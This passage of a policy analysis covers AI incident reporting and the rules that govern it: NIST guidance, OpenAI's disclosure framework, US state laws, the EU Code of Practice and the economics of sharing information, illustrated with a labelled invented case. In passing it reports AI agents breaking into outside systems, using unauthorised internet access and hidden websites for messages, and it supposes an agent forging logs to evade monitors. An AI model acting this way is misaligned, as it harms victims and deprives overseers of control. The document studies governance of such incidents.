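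NIST published its account of the workshop, Internal Report 8621, on 2 November. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the participants wanted common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, consistent terms for classifying them, and stronger contract provisions on notification and vendors' duties. They also explained why agents are hard to contain and investigate. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can respond differently to similar conditions, so evidence that nobody saved at the time is probably lost.

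The report also contains a plan, with no deadlines, to change SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to computer incidents. The agencies built the Key Practices on this guide, and both the industry coalition and the Japanese institute refer to it in their own texts, so a change to it would spread widely. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering two additions. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B is the one that would matter to a company like Moor, the invented freight firm, but it is less certain than Part A because NIST describes it only as possible.

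NIST's list of future work includes a separate document of voluntary principles for highly capable agents that stray outside their task during training and testing. This fairly describes the Key Practices, published 17 days earlier. Events seem to have led the agencies to publish them sooner than planned. The Key Practices cover the summer's incidents but leave the general guide unchanged.

### OpenAI's framework for itself

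In September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for tracking and disclosing misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), along with the first six reports under it. This was an improvement on the summer, when the public learned of some of the company's incidents from Hugging Face and from volunteers reading a wiki's edit history. Other developers can study the reports and look for the same behaviour in their own models.

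However, a framework built around misalignment focuses on the model, and victims have different needs. Researchers learn most from new behaviour, but a victim needs to hear about the damage even when the behaviour is familiar, as OpenAI considered the behaviour on the German wiki to be. There were also only six reports, while OpenAI had notified at least 100 organisations by early October, although one report on a type of behaviour may cover many victims.

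The clearest statement on the treatment of those victims is Kwon's promise in Sydney to notify them immediately. It is firmer than anything in the published accounts of the US guidance, but it is a unilateral promise that OpenAI can withdraw without anyone else's agreement.

### Two guides to preparing for incidents

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, aligned its framework (2026) with the same NIST guide. The framework has sections on communicating with regulators and sharing information with the wider security community. It also separates the responsibilities of an AI system's provider from those of the consumer, the organisation that uses it. Separating them in advance is useful because each may assume that the other is keeping the logs. Moor, like most of the victims of 2026, is neither a provider nor a consumer.

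Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) assumes that incidents are inevitable, so organisations need ways to detect them and limit the damage as well as prevent them. The institute argues that existing frameworks, including SP 800-61, do not adequately deal with systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe and whose behaviour nobody can control. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. The institute's document, AI-IRS, therefore assesses AI systems on observability (whether people can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it).

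This also matters for cooperation between organisations, although the institute writes about each organisation's own systems. The Australians in the invented case asked Larch to keep all of its agents off outside networks because they could not know which agents were affected. A developer that could show them which ones were affected would have grounds to ask for a narrower restriction. The institute addresses senior managers, incident-response teams and policymakers, and Japan AISI states in its summary that the document is not a list of best practices. Although it does not specify whom a duty engineer should call, the document would help a government decide what to demand of developers.

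### The missing duties between organisations

The table compares the US guidance and OpenAI's policy with the procedure that Larch signed in the invented case. The entries for OpenAI are based on Kwon's testimony.

| | Key Practices | OpenAI's policy | Larch's procedure (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Control incident or near-miss, judged on the developer's own criteria | Intrusion by one of its agents | Any agent action on a system Larch does not control |
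| Deadline | No number of hours in published accounts | Immediately, even with partial facts | Victim by hour 2, governments by hour 6, other developers by hour 12 |
| Named recipients | Affected parties, CISA, law enforcement, CAISSI, NSA | Affected parties | The victim, three governments, the other developers |
| Duties of the recipient | None in published accounts | None | Governments may restrict Larch's agents, but only for 48 hours |
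| Duties between developers | Voluntary sharing of lessons along the supply chain | None described | Technical warning to all signatories |
| Treatment of victims | Notice, timelines and transcripts | Notice | Notice that the victim can verify |
| Legal force | None | None | Signed agreement |
| Rehearsal | Drills recommended | No drill described; notice within 48 hours in New South Wales | None described |

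In both of the real columns, developers provide information and are promised very little in return. A developer that voluntarily reports a near-miss to CAISSI has no assurance, in the published accounts, that CAISSI will warn anyone else or how soon. Had OpenAI reported its agents' unauthorised internet access in May, other companies running similar tests would have heard about it only if officials had decided to pass it on. Those companies would not necessarily have been told under the supply-chain practice either, because competitors are not part of the chain that builds and hosts OpenAI's models. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information with their rivals, but under a private agreement, so outsiders cannot compare what they do with what they promised.

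This gap stems from the publishers' limited authority and has little to do with careless drafting. US agencies that publish voluntary advice for developers cannot bind a Japanese freight company or an Australian ministry, and a single developer cannot bind its competitors. Mutual duties require either a law or an agreement that each side has accepted. An agreement is quicker to write, but none of the texts published in 2026 is an agreement of this kind.

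A developer and the company that hosts its tests could create an enforceable duty to report incidents by writing the agencies' definition of a control incident and a 24-hour notice requirement into their contract. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and court proceedings. They also expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, even though the agencies state that they are not offering legal guidance. A victim who sued could then use a developer's failure to follow the three government agencies' recommendations as evidence against it. The lawyers cite no case for this prediction, and their profession would handle such disputes. If they are right, the practices would bind developers somewhat, but only after the harm and only when the victim could afford to sue.

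### Taking part and adopting

Some of the practices' intended users helped shape them. According to ExecutiveGov, members of Task Group 8, a group within NIST's consortium, gave feedback. MeriTalk describes the group as a forum for organisations that develop and test highly capable agents. Giving feedback does not commit a developer to adopting the practices. A developer may join such a group to learn early what is coming or to make the wording easier to comply with.

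A public statement of adoption would also mean little by itself, since the agencies let each developer define severity and choose when disclosure is appropriate. Outsiders could check the statement more easily if the developer also published its severity criteria and notification deadline. They could test the reporting channel themselves to see whether anyone answers. They can't observe drills or restart decisions, so for those they would have to rely on an auditor whom the developer allowed to publish the findings.

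## What does the law already make developers report, and what happens next?

AI-specific laws probably did not require developers to report most of the known incidents of 2026. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents to an authority. In the three states, an event generally counts only if someone is hurt, the damage is enormous, or a model deceives its own developer in a dangerous way. The EU's definition is wider, but it is unclear whether it covers an ordinary break-in.

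### Three states and one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models. These companies must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
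- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

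Deception is the only kind of incident that can qualify without anyone being harmed, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because researchers testing whether a model would deceive them would otherwise have to report every time it did. Apart from this exception, incidents inside the company count as much as incidents among its customers, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the model was in internal use.

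A Californian developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat California's four categories almost word for word but cut the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The deadline was one of the most contentious points in the New York negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois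 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three laws, only California's was in force during the incidents of 2026.

The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI was spending every two days to search its records for victims. New York and Illinois can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. In all three states, these fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no such fine if it doesn't.

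SB 53 also comes closer than any other part of US law to requiring a published response procedure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. If Larch, the invented developer, wrote in its framework that it would call the owner of an affected server within two hours, the state could fine it up to $1 million for failing to do so. But Larch decides what to promise, and it has a reason to keep its framework vague, because a vague framework is harder to violate. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit, with a redacted report made public, which should at least show whether a company does what it has written down.

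### Europe's sliding scale

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (its term for the most capable models) to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must comply with the Act in another way.

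A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A cybersecurity breach can spread while officials wait to hear about it, which may explain why its deadline is shorter than the one for a death.

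The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer intends to do. The developer can explain the root cause later, in updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's concern about hasty analysis.

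Signatories must also keep their documentation for at least five years, while many victims delete their logs after 90 days. Under the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, providers must tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

Developers don't have to report less serious events. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and doesn't require reports of incidents that aren't serious. The Code mentions near-misses only as background, when a developer finds a pattern of them connected to a serious incident. The state laws don't mention near-misses.

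| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or compromised weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | As California | As California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
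| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
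| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Confidential under Article 78 of the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Internal training and testing | Covered, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | As California | As California | Unclear for models not yet on the market |

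China has no close equivalent. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report any incident above the lowest of four grades within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four hours. But the duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, whether or not AI was involved. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into a computer abroad would probably have nothing to report under these measures, because its own network would be undamaged.

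### Larch's agent under each law

Suppose Larch had never signed a shared procedure. During a test, one of its agents enters Moor's server in Sydney. Nobody is hurt, and the duty engineer discovers the intrusion at 2 a.m. on Saturday.

In California, whether Larch must report the incident depends first on whether the agent deceived it. If the agent got out through a badly configured test, Larch has nothing to report. If the agent forged its logs to hide from Larch's monitors, in a test that wasn't designed to provoke this, Larch must decide whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If Larch decides it did, it has until Sunday two weeks later to report the incident.

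From January 2027, Larch would have to answer the same question under New York and Illinois law, and if the answer were yes, it would have to report by early Tuesday. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it might not cover an unreleased model that Larch trains and tests entirely in California.

Under the EU's Code, Larch might have until Thursday to report, because cyberattacks are among the breaches with a five-day deadline. But the Code provides that the Act's definitions prevail, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. If the agent only copied a few access keys and left, Larch could argue that it did no serious harm to any of these. If the model was unreleased, Larch could also argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models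 used only for research and development before they reach the market. The Code weakens both arguments, since signatories agree to interpret it in light of its safety purpose and to manage risks during development too. Both are still reasonable arguments for not reporting, but a cautious signatory would report by Thursday.

None of these four sets of rules requires Larch to tell Moor. Under the laws written for AI incidents, the developer describes the victim in a report to someone else. Other laws might require Larch to tell Moor, for instance if the server held personal data.

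The Medicare case is similar. Nothing in the public record suggests that the breach injured anyone or met California's test for deception. If it had qualified, California would have required OpenAI to report it by 27 August at the latest, 15 days after OpenAI's security team recorded it and two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. New York's deadline would have fallen around 15 August. But either report would have gone to an American state office, and Services Australia would have learned of the breach from it only if that office had passed the report on.

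### What the recipient must do

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports developers file. It may send them to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It doesn't have to warn anyone, and the list of possible recipients doesn't include other developers, foreign governments or victims. The Illinois General Assembly copied this arrangement.

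New York officials have more freedom. They may consider the need to coordinate with other agencies, and may pass a report to "other governmental entities". These could perhaps include a ministry in Canberra, although the legislators probably had American agencies in mind. Sharing is still discretionary, and in all three states an official could leave a report unread over a weekend and then tell nobody about it without breaking a rule.

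Each state must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These reports may help legislators see whether the law is working, but they will come too late to help other companies test for the faults behind those incidents.

In Europe, the developer's first report must include any action it recommends the authorities take. Officials can start from that recommendation, but the Code binds only the companies that sign it, so it can't oblige the AI Office to act on the recommendation or to warn other developers. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter were also worried about capacity, and when the Commission published it, they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for closer work with other jurisdictions.

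A reporting duty can therefore work as written without producing a shared response. Larch's invented procedure sent a technical warning to the other developers by the twelfth hour, but nothing in these laws requires such a warning.

The New York and Illinois laws contain one useful part of a response system. Every large developer must give the state three named contacts for official inquiries, so an official there shouldn't have to search for the right person in an emergency. Illinois will publish the list of developers but not their contact details. To reach a developer, a company like Moor would have to use the public contact channel that California requires developers to provide when they release a model, which may not be monitored at the weekend.

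### No general duty in Washington

As of autumn 2026, US federal law had no general duty to report AI incidents. Two bills in Congress, one on AI incident reporting and one known as FRONTIER, had stalled. The Springfield Business Journal reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, he said Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass anything similar and blamed the influence of special interests. Pritzker is a Democrat criticising a Republican president, so his explanation is partisan.

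The states have planned for federal action. Each lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's own reporting rule if state officials have designated the federal rule as at least as strict. The designated rule can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. A developer that chose this option and then failed to follow the designated rule would violate state law, so otherwise voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it.

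The Key Practices of October 2026 would probably not qualify in their present form, because published accounts of them mention no deadline in hours and Illinois also requires independent audits. If a later version included a 72-hour deadline, California and New York could give it legal force without waiting for Congress. Congress could also pass a law that overrides SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it.

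### The dispute over compulsion

The best reason to make reporting compulsory is that a company which reports alone puts itself at a disadvantage. It has to answer journalists and legislators, while a rival with the same problem says nothing and looks safer. Requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian committee in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting. That is easy to say when the existing duties cover so few of their incidents, and their support would carry more weight if they proposed a definition of a reportable incident that clearly covered the break-ins of 2026.

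The opposing worry is that a legal duty leads people to start by asking a lawyer whether an incident meets the definition, instead of asking who needs to know about it. The state reporting forms encourage this by requiring the developer to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. To report a deceptive model, someone at Larch would first have to argue in writing that the company's own product had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A careful lawyer would want to review that claim and might well conclude that the increase in risk was not material.

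Legislators have made this kind of delay somewhat harder. In California, the 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident, but a company might date discovery to the end of its internal analysis. The Illinois General Assembly closed most of that gap by starting the 72 hours when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate uses the same test but also allows the period to start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, with no rule for which prevails. California and Illinois also protect safety staff who tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the reporting law, so managers who hide an incident risk a colleague reporting it.

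Companies may also fear that their reports will be used against them. Signatories to the EU's Code recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether this will hold in practice, but compares it with EU data-breach law, where a notification doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. The state laws reassure companies less. They exempt reports from public-records requests, but include no safe harbour like Australia's. In Illinois, the developer must send its report to the attorney general, the only official who can sue it for a penalty under the state's Act.

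The worry about lawyers applies more to rules with high, vague thresholds than to mandatory reporting itself. A plainer trigger, like the one in Larch's invented procedure, would leave much less to interpret, and staff could report an event without having to predict a catastrophe. It would also produce more reports. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by October, and an office that received a notice for each would need enough technical staff to identify the urgent ones.

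We have little evidence yet of how companies behave under these duties, because only the Californian and European ones were in force in 2026 and individual reports under both are confidential. California's first summary, due from January 2027, may show how many incidents the state has reviewed. A count of zero could mean that nothing qualified or that developers had read the definition narrowly.

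## What does a developer gain or lose by accepting published rules?

Few of the known incidents of 2026 met a legal definition, so a developer that warns its rivals or calls a victim within hours mostly does so by choice. It benefits most when its main competitors do the same. If it is the only one to accept published rules, it gives its rivals warnings and its critics a standard to hold it to, but gets little in return.

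### What a developer stands to gain

The most direct gain is early warning. Frontier developers build similar systems and test them in similar ways, so a fault found at one company may also exist at others. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* gives the example of a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards and may work elsewhere before any single company has finished its own review. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance for AI security. They were judging what would help the field, though, which may not benefit the company that shares.

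Shared rules might also protect careful companies from the consequences of a competitor's failure. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, US lawmakers proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Both bills would apply to companies that had nothing to do with the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that some security experts had long thought politicians would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident.

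A shared procedure could limit the damage from such an accident, and the other developers could show that they follow the rules the failing company broke. This might not help them much while the public is angry. In a poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and people who think so may not care which companies followed the rules.

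Published rules can limit governments as well as companies. In the invented case, the Australians could restrict Larch's agents for at most 48 hours, which is easier to plan around than an open-ended order to halt. But vague definitions make rules less predictable. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and that four years later nobody has settled which incidents count.

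Customers and investors may also value a developer that has committed itself to published rules. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors dislike liabilities they can't estimate, and Anthropic's prospectus warns of "unknown legal risks" from rogue agents, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. A developer with tested rules for telling victims about incidents gives investors something to check. But the rules have to be strict enough that a developer could break them, and xAI's statement that it "may notify" law enforcement is not, because it doesn't require xAI to notify anyone.

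The first workable text often becomes the model for later law, as California's four categories did in New York and Illinois. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, hopes that the company's framework for reporting incidents will inform federal policy. A company whose definition becomes law has helped decide how many of its own incidents count. In June, OpenAI had asked Congress to turn the main state laws into a federal law that would override state law. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal standards and tests existed, no working rules would apply until they did.

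Most of these gains shrink if competitors stay out. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect developers to hesitate unless they are sure competitors will take part and face the same business risks. A developer could therefore sign on condition that the rules take effect only once named rivals have signed too.

### What it stands to lose

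Anything a developer reports may be used as evidence against it. Kolt and colleagues add that a company required to disclose its safety test results may decide to test less rigorously. In mid-October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It is unclear whether the suit relies on anything the company disclosed, so it is weak evidence that developers are punished for disclosure.

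The record of an incident can also reveal how a company builds and tests its models. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share the details of a model's development only with governments, and tell competitors about risks, harms and remedies. Larch's report to its rivals would describe what the agent did in Moor's server but leave out the model's architecture, data and computing power. Kolt and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw, because a technique for keeping a model under control may also make the model more capable. Developers could also use the exception to withhold more than it was meant to protect. OpenAI's June proposal lets companies redact their public safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and Khan considers these categories broad enough to cover almost anything.

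The company that reports most honestly may look like the most dangerous one. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing names from the reports that go to other developers, but Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so the others could often guess which one filed a report. Staying silent is also risky, and reporting does a company less harm when somebody else is likely to find out anyway. By 9 September, according to The Business Times, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned messages, which made the company look secretive as well as careless.

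A shared procedure also raises competition law concerns, because it is an agreement among competitors. A technical warning to rivals is probably fairly safe, but a rule that every signatory must pause training after a serious incident is riskier. Companies that jointly delay their products are restricting supply, whatever their motive. Lehane wants leading developers to start on voluntary standards now, and wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. A developer's lawyers may well ask for a statute that permits a joint pause before they let the company sign.

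Publication also makes a broken promise easier to prove, because outsiders know what the developer promised. A court or regulator can usually demand an unpublished procedure too, so keeping the rules private would give Larch only limited protection. The extra exposure comes from people who would otherwise not have known the rules existed, such as Moor, journalists and Larch's customers.

### Why companies free-ride

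Economists studied a similar choice after the US government began encouraging companies to share information about computer security. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn show that companies that share can reach the same level of protection for less money, because each benefits from what the others have paid to learn.

For example, suppose Larch and an imaginary rival, Alder, would each have to spend $10 million to make their tests acceptably safe. If they each share a quarter of what they learn, each needs to spend only $8 million, because the information it receives saves it $2 million. If reporting costs each company $0.5 million in legal fees and damage to its reputation, each pays $8.5 million in total, which is still less than $10 million.

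But Larch does even better if it keeps quiet while Alder reports. Alder then has to spend the full $10 million, plus $0.5 million for reporting. A quarter of what Alder learns saves Larch $2.5 million, so Larch spends only $7.5 million.

| Cost to each company | Alder shares | Alder keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Larch shares | Larch $8.5m, Alder $8.5m | Larch $10.5m, Alder $7.5m |
| Larch keeps quiet | Larch $7.5m, Alder $10.5m | Larch $10m, Alder $10m |

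Whatever Alder does, Larch saves money by keeping quiet, and Alder can work out the same thing. Both keep quiet and pay $10 million. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that without some added incentive companies will free-ride in this way and spend too little on security. (Larch and Alder may behave better if they expect to face the same choice many times.)

Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. If Alder shares, Larch would now rather share too and pay $8.5 million than keep quiet, receive nothing and pay $10 million. A company could still send in trivial reports and hold back the important ones. To discourage this, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually while they take part in good faith, although someone would have to decide what counts as good faith.

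Exchanging warnings works only if they stay among the members. The procedure itself can be public, but a company that publishes full accounts of its incidents, as OpenAI began to do in September, gives them to every rival, including those that publish nothing.

Gal-Or and Ghose add competition for customers in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes, and larger firms gain more from it. Sharing and spending on security also reinforce each other. In the 2003 model, by contrast, companies that share spend less, and their protection may rise or fall as a result. If AI developers behave as in the 2003 model, a sharing agreement might reduce their spending on safety without improving safety much.

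Business customers can switch between frontier models fairly easily, which on Gal-Or and Ghose's account is a reason to share information. But competition discourages sharing when the information helps a rival catch up, or when customers leave the company that admits a fault. An explanation of why an agent learned to evade its monitors might reveal a good deal about how the developer trains its agents, while a warning about a misconfigured test reveals little.

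Both models describe companies that defend themselves against attackers and suffer when the defence fails. In 2026 the danger came from the developers' own agents, and much of the harm fell on outsiders such as Services Australia and the teacher with the chemistry wiki. A developer deciding what to share will mainly consider the harm that comes back to it through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, so it may share even less than the models suggest.

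The example with Larch and Alder also assumes that companies report truthfully and understand what they are reporting. A developer may not know for weeks why its agent did something. The $1.5 million that each company saves by sharing is also trivial compared with the value of releasing a model a month before a competitor. If sharing a warning delays Larch by a month, it will probably keep quiet under any of these arrangements.

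### What the US safe harbour covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) is the closest thing in US law to a safe harbour for this kind of sharing. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its protections. Companies may exchange cybersecurity information with one another without antitrust liability. They are also protected from liability for monitoring their own systems and for passing on personal information related to a threat. The information they share is exempt from public-records requests and keeps its legal privilege and trade-secret status, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

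The Act was in force in early November 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with a second brief lapse. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Industry groups told Congress in July that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

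Despite such warnings, the lapse of CISA 2015 in 2025 appears to have had a limited effect on actual sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may share for reasons that have little to do with legal protection. They may also have guessed that Congress would renew the Act retroactively, which it did in February 2026 (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A lapse of a few weeks is weak evidence of what would happen if the law expired permanently.

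The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", terms that probably cover an AI agent's own misconduct only in part. The flaw in the Medicare portal and the method the agent used to get through it probably qualify. An account of why the agent sought the data, or why OpenAI's staff took a month to tell anyone, fits those terms much less well. If an agent made an unauthorised payment without hacking anything, there might be no protected information to share.

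The protections that Perkins Coie lists also concern monitoring and sharing. None of them covers the break-in, so a victim could still sue over the damage. That seems right, because a company shouldn't be able to escape liability for an intrusion by reporting it. Kolt and colleagues likewise want a safe harbour only for liability that arises from taking part in reporting. In its June proposal, OpenAI accepts liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour, but Khan notes that the company states this as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard.

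### What the FTC inquiry means for candour

On 30 September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts, and FTC investigations can end in civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards.

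The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began the investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV Profit. The dates therefore don't support the idea that the two companies were in trouble because they had made disclosures. A subpoena can also reach documents about incidents that a company never disclosed, so staying silent in July would not have kept OpenAI out of the inquiry.

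Lawyers still have reasons to advise caution. The FTC looks for deception by comparing what a company says with what it does, so a public promise to notify victims immediately gives it one more statement to check. The agency can also demand a company's frank internal review of an incident. Companies may respond by conducting these reviews under legal privilege or writing less down, which would leave other developers with less to learn from. The FTC is also expected to examine METR, which reviewed the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI, and this could make outside reviewers more reluctant to do such work.

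A narrow safe harbour like Australia's would help. The FTC could promise not to use a notice against a company that sent it within hours, and still gather its own evidence about the incident. Nothing in the public accounts of the inquiry suggests that the FTC has offered this.

### Public statements and binding acts

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourns and to require testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wants developers to give "prompt written notice" to affected parties. The duty would apply when a model in development or evaluation gets around another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys that organisation's protected systems or confidential information.

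OpenAI's call would probably have covered the Medicare breach, but it would probably have missed the German wiki, which was open to editing, and any attempt that failed. It also leaves out agents that customers are already using, and it uses the word "prompt" rather than giving a number of hours. OpenAI published the call on the same day, California time, that it finally emailed Services Australia about the breach.

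NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* describes OpenAI's call for rules as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. But the legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could influence only the governor, who signed two of them the same day.

Supporting a federal law may carry little risk for a similar reason. An Axios article from October, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), reported that AI executives know regulation has no chance of passing at present but want to shape what US leaders turn to after a catastrophe. Even so, OpenAI has published wording that legislators can quote back to it, which would have been unwise if it meant to fight such duties.

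According to the same report, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after a large AI disaster. They think the disaster would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. This shows that the companies take the risk of a backlash seriously, but a joint exercise on who would call whom during such an attack would be better evidence that they want shared rules.

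Companies also described their own response plans when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveyed developers for a safety index in November 2025. OpenAI said it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, and could quickly withdraw a model worldwide, as it had done with an update that flattered users too much. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a fuller list, including a named incident commander, a live drill within the past year and a 24-hour line to government agencies.

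The companies gave these answers themselves, before the incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue. The plans they describe are internal, except for Z.ai's line of contact with the government, and neither answer mentions calling a victim or warning a competitor. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

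The table shows what a developer risks by going back on each kind of commitment.

| What developers did | What happens if they don't follow it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI called for federal rules and endorsed state bills | Criticism |
| OpenAI and Z.ai described their response plans in a survey | Criticism |
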